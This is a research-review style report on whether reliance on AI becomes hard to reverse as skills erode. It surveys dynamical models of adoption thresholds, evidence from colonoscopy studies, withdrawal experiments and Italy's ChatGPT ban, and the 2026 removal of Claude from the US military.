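The model has one result that developers might not expect. Making AI output more varied sounds like a cure for the loss of originality, and it is, but it also weakens the brake. When Frigerio and colleagues cut c from 0.25 to 0.10 at ρ = 1, the tipping threshold barely moved, from 0.96 to 0.95, while the recovery threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.65. (They held everything else fixed, and don't conclude that uniform output is desirable.)

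### One person who stops using AI

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) independently develops a similar model and first removes the originality penalty and the random switching. Without skill erosion, the population in this model would adopt AI when b rose above 1 and drop it when b fell below 1, so any gap between the thresholds for adopting and dropping AI must come from skill erosion.

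The tipping threshold stays at 1. A lone AI user among experts earns b while the experts earn 1, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1.

Returning to work without AI is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI, nobody has any skill left, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. For illustration, suppose also that people reconsider how they work about once a week, and that a person who practises closes 63% of the gap to full skill in five weeks. After t weeks the holdout's skill is 1 − e^(−t/5).

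The holdout may give up before getting far. Each week the holdout looks at another person, who is certain to be an AI user. If earnings have only a slight influence on copying (the "weak-selection" case), the holdout goes back to AI with a probability of about one half. Holdouts therefore last two weeks on average, and ρ is 2/5 = 0.4. Their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is

½ ∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−t/5)) e^(−t/2) dt = ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29

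During those weeks, some AI users copy the holdout and work unaided. Like an infection, unaided work then spreads if each holdout recruits more than one other before giving up, and dies out if each recruits fewer. Lambiotte shows that each recruits more than one exactly when the holdouts' average skill exceeds the payoff of AI. With the influence of earnings used in Lambiotte's simulations, holdouts whose average skill is 0.1 above the AI payoff recruit 1.17 others each, and those whose average is 0.1 below it recruit 0.85.

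The population therefore returns only if b falls below about 0.29. When earnings influence copying more strongly, the least skilled holdouts give up first, those who remain are better, and the threshold rises to 0.32. Simulations agree: when Lambiotte put 20 holdouts among 10,000 unskilled AI users, the chance of a return vanished between a benefit of 0.30 and 0.34. (The closeness of 0.32 to the 0.325 of Frigerio and colleagues is a coincidence. Their figure comes mostly from the originality penalty, which is absent here.)

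In a model, skill erosion by itself can make AI adoption hard to reverse. It can produce a tipping threshold of 1 and a recovery threshold of 0.32, even with no adoption cost and no contract to break. A little random switching narrows the gap because it keeps people in both groups for others to copy. If 2% of decisions are random, the population tips at 0.82 and returns at 0.48.

### Relearning and erosion do different work

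The speed of forgetting, the main worry in most discussions of deskilling, has no effect on the recovery threshold in Lambiotte's model. A population that has relied on AI for long enough has no skill left, whether it lost the skill in a month or a year, so the threshold depends instead on how quickly a holdout can relearn it. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49.

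Erosion also affects how easily a population becomes dependent on AI. The table uses the same illustrative weeks as above, and relearning always takes five weeks. The third column gives the share of AI users above which a population becomes fully dependent at a benefit of 0.6, if its skills have had time to adjust. The last column comes from an experiment with a temporary boost.

| Weeks for skill to erode | Returns below a benefit of | Dividing line at a benefit of 0.6 | Boost that locks the population in |
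|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 71% | 21 weeks |
| 5 | 0.32 | 59% | 16 weeks |
| 2.5 | 0.32 | 48% | 13 weeks |

Lambiotte concludes that retraining people who return to unaided work should change the recovery threshold, while AI tools that keep their users mentally engaged should only slow the decline. The conclusion about engaging tools depends on Lambiotte's assumption that skill always erodes to zero eventually. Frigerio and colleagues allow for a floor, a level of skill that people keep however long they use AI, and this floor does move the recovery threshold. With their originality penalty of 0.25 and no random switching, a floor of one half raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. With a floor above about 0.73, or about 0.47 when ρ is 1, the gap closes. A tool that halves the rate of skill loss is therefore quite different from one that lets people keep half their skill indefinitely,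 although a short trial might not distinguish the two.

Because ρ is a ratio, giving holdouts twice as much time has roughly the same effect on the recovery threshold as teaching them twice as fast. This may be the most useful part of the model for an office. A team that goes back to human work will probably fail if it has to match the AI's output within weeks, even if it would have outperformed the AI within a year.

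### A temporary advantage with a permanent effect

In the boost experiment, Lambiotte starts with a population of mostly unaided workers and a benefit of 0.6, which lies between the two thresholds. He raises the benefit to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might, and then restores it to 0.6. Throughout, 2% of decisions are random. After a boost of 15 time units, none of 20 simulated populations still relied on AI at the end of the run. After 16 units, 30% did, and after 17, all did. If people reconsider weekly, 17 units are about four months.

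That cutoff comes at about 24 units and is more gradual when fewer decisions are random (0.5%), because AI use starts growing from a smaller and more variable group. More generally, a free trial or a suspended rule can end on schedule and still leave people dependent if it lasts several times as long as the skill takes to erode.

The same equations imply that a temporary ban on AI could reverse adoption, much as removing the fish can clear a murky lake. If nobody may use AI, everyone relearns, and with the five-week figure average skill passes 0.6 in less than five weeks. AI with a benefit of 0.6 then no longer earns more than unaided work, so the ban can end. But this assumes that the same people are still there to relearn, which an agency that has let 60 caseworkers go can't assume.

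Lambiotte also varied the benefit gradually, and the results show that a delayed response can make hysteresis look larger than it is. With 2% random decisions, the true thresholds are 0.82 and 0.48, a gap of 0.34. When the benefit rises from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years and later falls at the same speed, the population switches at 1.11 on the way up and 0.19 on the way down. An observer would report a gap of 0.92, most of it due to delay. To get within a few hundredths of the true thresholds, Lambiotte had to spread each change over the equivalent of 70 years.

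### Who still has the skill

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on how many people use AI at the start, the population's average skill, and how that skill is divided between AI users and everyone else. Consider 1,000 people, 700 of whom use AI, at a benefit of 0.6. Of the 1,000, 600 are fully skilled and 400 have no skill. If all 300 people who work unaided are skilled, the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations predicts that the population will return to unaided work. If only 60 of those 300 are skilled and the other 540 skilled people use AI, everyone ends up using AI.

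In this setting, a unit of skill has about three times as much influence in an unaided worker as in an AI user, because people copy what they can see. A skilled person who works unaided shows others that unaided work is worthwhile, while a skilled AI user does not and also gradually loses the skill. Average skill alone predicted the outcome of 86% of the simulated runs. The average skill of each group, together with the spread of skill among the unaided workers, predicted 97%.

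That favours a standing team that works without AI over occasional practice for everyone. But the team's advantage depends on other workers imitating it, which they aren't free to do in an office where a manager assigns the work. The team would still preserve the knowledge and could train others.

### One user and one tool

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, finds the same kind of trap in a single person, with nobody to imitate. The person's competence s is what remains when someone takes the tool away, and reliance y is the share of steps the person hands to the tool. With Krakauer's baseline values,

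ds/dt = (1 − y)(T − s) − 1.2ys

A person's competence grows toward a ceiling T as they perform steps themselves, and shrinks as the tool performs steps for them. Their reliance on the tool rises when it is available and their competence has fallen below about one half, because a struggling person is tempted to hand over more. Reliance falls when the tool is unavailable.

Availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, replaces the benefit. A competent user stays competent until availability passes 0.87, then collapses to a competence of about 0.07. The user recovers only if availability falls below 0.38. At an availability of 0.6, a user's competence can remain at either 0.99 or 0.19. For someone whose reliance has settled, competence moves toward the higher level if it starts above 0.67 and toward the lower level if it starts below.

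Krakauer emphasizes prior learning most. A person who has never learned the task becomes dependent once availability exceeds 0.38, while a well-trained person stays independent until 0.87. Two people with the same calculator can therefore end up in opposite, lasting states if one learned arithmetic before owning it and the other learned afterward. Krakauer advises teaching arithmetic before calculators, and programming before coding agents. The two numbers match the recovery and tipping thresholds because an untrained person starts out next to the dependent state and stays there whenever that state exists. The effect of prior learning thus reflects the same hysteresis and doesn't count as separate evidence for it.

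The ceiling T is the tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that a user can reconstruct. A map has a high ceiling and satellite navigation has a low one. If the ceiling is below the level at which people are tempted to hand over work, every user's competence collapses, however skilled they were. The equation more or less assumes this result, so the claim is weaker than it looks. When an expert picks up an opaque tool, Krakauer sets their starting competence at the tool's ceiling instead of at their own level. Without that step, the equation would make an expert above the ceiling lose competence by practising unaided, which makes little sense for a navigator who learned from maps.

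Krakauer also describes a population that can become trapped in dependence, but because of how the tool's reliability changes, not because skills erode. In Krakauer's equations, the tool fails less often as more people rely on it and never fails when everyone does, which is closer to Arthur's increasing returns.

### Can skill fall too low to recover?

In all the models so far, a person with no skill relearns as readily as anyone else. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume instead that learning requires some existing capability. If H is human capability, D the share of work that people delegate to AI, and α and β the speeds of learning and forgetting, then

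dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The 0.01 is a small allowance for teaching people who know nothing. Delegation grows whenever the AI's capability K exceeds H, and people also follow one another. K is scaled so that 1 means the AI matches human experts. In simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, and falls to 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues put the critical level of K at about 0.85. By their measure, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023.

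In the underlying equations, full dependence is stable at every value of K, however bad the AI, because people with no skill never find that the AI performs worse than they do. Like the irreversible lake, the model therefore has no recovery threshold.

Park and colleagues go further and say that even removing the AI completely could not restore capability on a practical timescale, but their equation implies a faster recovery. With the AI gone (D = 0), relearning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns, and capability rises from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. If relearning didn't depend on existing skill, the same recovery would take 0.7/α. With a five-week learning time, those times are 23 weeks and three and a half weeks. Their own estimate is about 20 times longer than 4.6/α because it assumes relearning stays as slow as it is at the start. In this model, people stay trapped because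 they keep delegating. If someone makes them stop, they recover, though several times more slowly than in Lambiotte's model.

Park and colleagues are unusual in comparing their model with data. They fitted the forgetting rate to four results on students, doctors, navigators and pilots, but used one observation and one adjustable parameter for each, so a good fit was guaranteed, as they more or less concede. They also fitted 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and explained 95% of the variation with three parameters. This second fit used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI, and treated it as an input rather than something the model predicts. It therefore tests how skill responds to technology, but not whether lost skill leads to more delegation, which is the feedback that creates the threshold.

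### Which assumptions carry the result

Lambiotte tested several changes to a version with some originality penalty, in which 2% of decisions are random. The table shows how wide the range with two stable states remains after each change.

| Change to the model | Distance between thresholds |
|---|---|
| None (tips at 0.845, returns at 0.610) | 0.24 |
| People copy only those who earn more | 0.20 |
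| Skill erodes half or twice as fast | 0.23 |
| AI-assisted work gains 0.2 per unit of the user's skill | 0.14 |
| AI-assisted work gains 0.4 per unit of the user's skill | 0.05 |

The way people copy one another matters little. Frigerio and colleagues likewise found that hysteresis persists when the originality penalty grows faster or more slowly with AI use, although the population may then tip to or from partial adoption. Both papers also agree on the effect of individual skill histories, finding that the gap narrows as people stick to their choices for longer.

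The assumption that an unskilled person gets as much out of AI as an expert matters far more. If experts get more, losing skill also makes AI-assisted work worse, so dependence reinforces itself less. At a gain of 0.4, the gap nearly disappears. How much skill adds probably varies by task, since checking an AI's legal argument takes a lawyer but following a navigation app takes no skill in navigation. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) makes AI's contribution strictly proportional to unaided ability and still finds a self-reinforcing cycle, in a model where people also choose how much to practise. So if AI helps skilled people more, the trap that Lambiotte describes is weaker, but a trap can still arise in other models.

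Foresight is the assumption that I would expect to matter most for institutions.

In Lambiotte's basic model, nobody's earnings depend on what anyone else does, so one person can go back to unaided work without others having to do the same. At a benefit of 0.6, an AI user with no skill who did this would earn less than with AI for just under five weeks and would make up the whole loss after about eleven. People in the model stay dependent only because they compare today's earnings and give up unaided work too early, so anyone who planned a few months ahead would stop using AI.

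The trap remains, because the time to break even grows in proportion to the time it takes to relearn the skill. If relearning takes two years instead of five weeks, breaking even takes about four and a half years, which is longer than many budgets run. In *Cognitive Debt*, people who value output today above regained skill later respond to an AI failure by using more AI, which is the right choice given what they value. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) attributes lock-in instead to a prisoner's dilemma in which each person gains by delegating without checking, but everyone's standards suffer.

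Both population models also assume that everyone is identical apart from their history and equally likely to meet everyone else. Neither paper tests what happens if people differ in how fast they learn or how much AI helps them. People would then probably tip at different points, and the population might shift gradually instead of making the jump shown in the models.

These models also keep the AI itself fixed, except for its benefit. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lets the quality of AI and of its training data depend on how people use AI. In its simulation, growing reliance can push both people and AI into a worse state with less variety. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), AI can strengthen human reasoning as well as weaken it. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026),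 more AI assistance lowers people's skill in the long run, but their productivity falls only if skills decay fast enough.

The largest gap is in the data. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model, so 0.32 and 17 weeks are illustrations and unsuitable for regulation. Krakauer fitted how fast unused skills decay, with half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 for physical ones, but chose the other values that produce the thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect and proposes testing for them directly by raising a tool's availability until its users lose competence, then lowering it to see at what level competence returns. Until someone runs such a test, the speed of forgetting is the best-measured quantity in these models, but the recovery threshold in Lambiotte's model depends on the speed of relearning.

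## What happens to people's work and skill when AI is taken away?

In the models, people keep relying on AI because their own skill has faded. Testing this on real people requires taking the AI away and watching what they do. Their output may fall for several reasons. They may need a few days to rearrange their work (disruption). They may try as hard as before but do worse (lost skill). Or they may be able to do the work but not want to, so they skip it, refuse it or find a way around the ban (unwillingness).

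When output falls after an AI system is removed, the cause may be disruption, which passes by itself; lost skill, which comes back only with practice; or unwillingness, which can change with pay or supervision. Only lost skill drives the trap in the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues. A single measurement of output soon after removal isn't enough to identify which of the three caused the fall.

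### How quickly unused skills fade

People lose skills they don't use, with or without AI. Krakauer takes the rate of skill loss from a 1998 meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 studies. The average loss was close to zero right after training and 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. After a loss that large, someone who started in the middle of a newly trained group would perform at about the 8th percentile of that group's original results. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded faster than those that depend on physical speed.

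The meta-analysis measures skill loss from the end of training, so it describes recent learners better than people with decades of practice. Airline pilots are a closer match for experts who work with machines. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Krakauer also cites evidence that pilots' manual skill depends on recent practice, not total experience.

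Experts can lose skill to automation, but unevenly and probably over months. Using AI for 15 minutes in an experiment can't cause that kind of loss, so if people's work suffers afterwards, something else is responsible.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, the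 usual measure of quality, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies this as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. But the clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests the extra workload could explain the decline. The later patients included more men, which should raise detection, but were slightly younger, which should lower it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. They could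 not adjust for hurried examinations, because they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. A change in workload or patients would be a simple explanation. Lost skill could also explain the drop, but only if the doctors' skill had declined by more than the AI could offset.

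The decline was also concentrated in a few doctors. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. On these figures, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, although they did only 27% of the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues say the large falls at the clinics with the highest starting rates may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The same could be true of the five women.

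Another objection seems weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the absence of a significant decline in either adenomas per examination or the detection of advanced adenomas. But adenomas per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop was just short of statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare (about six per hundred examinations) that the study could have missed a change of almost half.

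The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study doesn't show what happens once AI is gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The measure was the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

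| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. If the two measures are comparable, it excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate.

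There are two reasons to be careful with this result. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. They also averaged 174 examinations each after the removal, so a loss that wore off within the first twenty would hardly affect the total. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reconcile the two studies, but they would also be consistent if the Polish doctors had never lost any skill.

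Other evidence from colonoscopy suggests there is no lasting harm, but it is not conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though this may only reflect the experience doctors gained over such a long period. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked training with AI to better unaided work later, but their study included only six doctors.

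### Experiments that remove AI after minutes

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but most of them are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked on fractions or reading questions with a GPT-5 assistant, and the other without one. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone answered the same three final questions alone.

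| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could reach three by using the AI. When they screened people with a test before introducing the AI, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

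The skipped questions help separate unwillingness from ability. If the AI group had skipped no more often than the other group and had solved the additional questions at its usual rate, the gap would have been roughly 40% smaller in each experiment. This somewhat overstates the role of unwillingness, because people tend to skip questions they can't solve. Participants also had little reason to persist in the fraction experiments, where their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

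The rest of the gap is probably due to missed practice, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions and the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems. In the second experiment, people who used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had it. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomized, though the groups had similar scores at the start. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

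*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such experiments, likewise warns that a drop straight after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment. It also describes a trial in which almost a thousand high-school students practised with or without an AI tutor based on GPT-4. Students who could use the tutor freely earned practice grades 48% higher than those without it, but scored 17% lower than them in an exam after it was removed. Exams give students a reason to try, so low motivation is a less likely explanation here. The students who used the tutor freely seem to have learned less while practising.

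Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used before, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored about 50% and the others about 67%. Using the AI didn't save a significant amount of time. Four developers who had the AI write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, but the hint-seekers in the fraction experiment showed a similar pattern.

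None of this is skill erosion as defined in the models, where people start out skilled. It still matters for institutions, because a benefits office that hands its claims to AI may have assessors who once learned the work, but new staff no longer learn it.

### Experiments that found no loss

In some experiments, people did as well or better once the AI was gone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, when they also wrote better essays without AI.

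The time limit may partly explain why the results differ from those of Shen and Tamkin, who told developers to finish as fast as they could. Students who saved time on writing could spend it on reading. Most of those who used AI had it explain things. The few who had it write for them had lost their advantage in essay quality a week later.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnosed a business problem and replied to an email about it, some of them with AI. Those who'd had AI did no worse on the unaided questions that followed, and the less educated among them did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). But the questions were about the same business problem, so they tested what people remembered and understood of work they had just done with AI, not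 whether they could handle a new case alone.

How people perform once AI is taken away may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

Even a longer experiment does not clearly show lost skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. By week 4, their unaided accuracy after the discussions was 15.3% lower than at the start, but their unaided accuracy *before* the discussions had not changed significantly. If they had lost the skill, both should have fallen. More likely, something about the conversation itself, such as fatigue or misplaced confidence,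 affected the judgments right after it.

A manager who sees only AI-assisted work can easily misjudge how well people would do without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they would do alone afterwards. The benefits office would have the same problem if it judged its assessors' skill by the decisions they make with AI.

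### Italy's ban and chatbot outages

Sudden withdrawals of AI show what happens in real workplaces, with the colleagues, deadlines and established routines that experiments leave out. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

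A recovery within days suggests disruption rather than lost skill. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few people had had time to lose much skill. But the programmers may not have gone back to working without AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, and they attribute the disruption to the time people lost finding a way back to ChatGPT. If so, the rebound shows how quickly people can evade a ban but is weak evidence of how well they work without AI.

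Even the initial drop is uncertain. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, reports a short-term rise in output among less experienced Italian programmers and a decline on routine tasks among experienced ones. Cruces and colleagues cite the same research as showing the opposite, that the gap widened in favour of experienced users. The ban is therefore weak evidence for any particular loss from withdrawing AI.

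Outages are shorter still. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that stock trading declined while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with recent news. This suggests some investors had come to use it to read the news. But people who expect the service back in a few hours can wait, so they may only be postponing work during an outage. An office facing a permanent withdrawal would have to reorganize, which would be more disruptive at first but might work better after a month.

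### People who would rather not go back

The clearest evidence that some people are unwilling to work without AI comes from an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays experienced open-source developers to list tasks they plan to do, then decides at random whether they may use AI for each one. In the first round, in early 2025, AI made the developers 19% slower. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that a later round was hard to interpret because more developers declined to take part, as they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

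METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some of the reluctance would presumably disappear if the pay were higher. A developer who refuses to do a task by hand may still be able to do it. The developers probably held back the tasks on which AI saved them the most time, and refusing to do those without AI is sensible whether or not any skill has faded. The reluctance would count as hysteresis only if it were greater than that of similar developers who had never used AI, and such developers are becoming hard to find.

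Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The problem went away only when they moved to another platform, where they could record participants' screens. These were online workers paid a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly, so compliance would probably be higher in an office with managers present. Still, these results and the evasion in Italy suggest that banning AI from a task won't get people to do it themselves unless someone checks.

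### How fast does skill come back?

In Lambiotte's model, the recovery threshold depends on how quickly people relearn a skill. Measuring that speed would mean taking AI away from people who had relied on it for months and testing them repeatedly until their scores stopped rising. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the experiments did this. Liu and colleagues tested people once, within minutes of removing the AI. Contractor and Reyes retested their participants after a week, but to see how much new knowledge they had kept. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, but reported a single average for the whole period after the removal.

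In their model, Frigerio and colleagues assume that people learn at the measured speed of forgetting, and Lambiotte also sets the two rates equal by default. There is no particular reason why they should match.

Limited evidence suggests that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later learned them again. After a month he had forgotten most of each list, but relearning it took about a fifth less time. Judging claims or reading scans is very different from reciting syllables, but if the same holds there, former assessors would recover their skill sooner than new recruits could be trained. The gap between the thresholds would then be narrower for an office that still has its old staff than for one that has replaced them with people who learned the job with AI, because the replacements,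 like Shen and Tamkin's developers, may have no earlier skill to relearn.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes an experiment that could separate lost skill from changes in effort or case difficulty. An organisation would give an AI tool to its teams in random order, test all of them on comparable cases without the tool, and separately randomize extra training. To measure relearning as well, the organisation would need to take the tool away from some teams and keep testing them.

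The Norwegian data may already allow a rough first estimate. If doctors lose skill and regain it with practice, they should find fewer polyps in their first twenty examinations after the AI is removed than in their last twenty. But with six experienced doctors, each group would have only 120 examinations, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 11 percentage points. A loss would have to be roughly twice as large as the one reported from Poland to show up reliably.

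## What did it take to remove Claude from the US military?

The chatbot outages lasted hours and Italy's ban about four weeks, but in February 2026 the US government ordered its military to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, permanently. The military was using Claude to analyse intelligence and help plan operations, and much of its daily work depended on the model. Two lawsuits have made an unusual amount of the story public.

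### How Claude got in

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War.) From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model the military approved for classified networks, Reuters reported in Air Force Times in March 2026.

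The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for the first and thought AI made the second possible in ways that existing law had not foreseen. The Pentagon held that the military must be able to use technology "for all lawful purposes", in the words of a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

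On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

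The six-month period is evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. The Pentagon had declared Claude a security risk, yet it wanted to keep using it for another six months, and Rosen (2026) notes reports that it was relying extensively on Claude in its war with Iran. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in court. Hegseth's wording also meant from the start that the military would switch suppliers, since he never asked it to do the work without AI.

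### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court in San Francisco took a different view, and in May Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the split left Anthropic barred from new defence contracts but free to continue working for other agencies.

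On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and called the broad measures against it "illegal and baseless". The ban stayed in force because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit still had to rule on the other designation (Deutscher, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*). On 25 September that court upheld the ban by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's restrictions (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

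On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The San Francisco court said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and neither case was about whether it could stop buying Claude. The litigation mattered for the removal mainly because it meant Claude might come back.

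### What staff and contractors had to do

Before the ban, an official warned that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". The hard part was everything people had built around the model, as with the open-source applications that Kim studied.

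The main example is Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Many of its prompts and automated workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A Reuters source said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers stood to lose the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Replacements also needed security certification, which could take 12 to 18 months, according to Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security.

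Some tasks went back to people for a while. An official told Reuters that staff were querying large datasets by hand in some cases, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. So at least some of them could still do the work, though nobody has published how much slower or less accurate they were.

Many users didn't want to change. A contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok model often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to proceed slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline, and contractors were considering ways to remove Claude that would let them restore it quickly.

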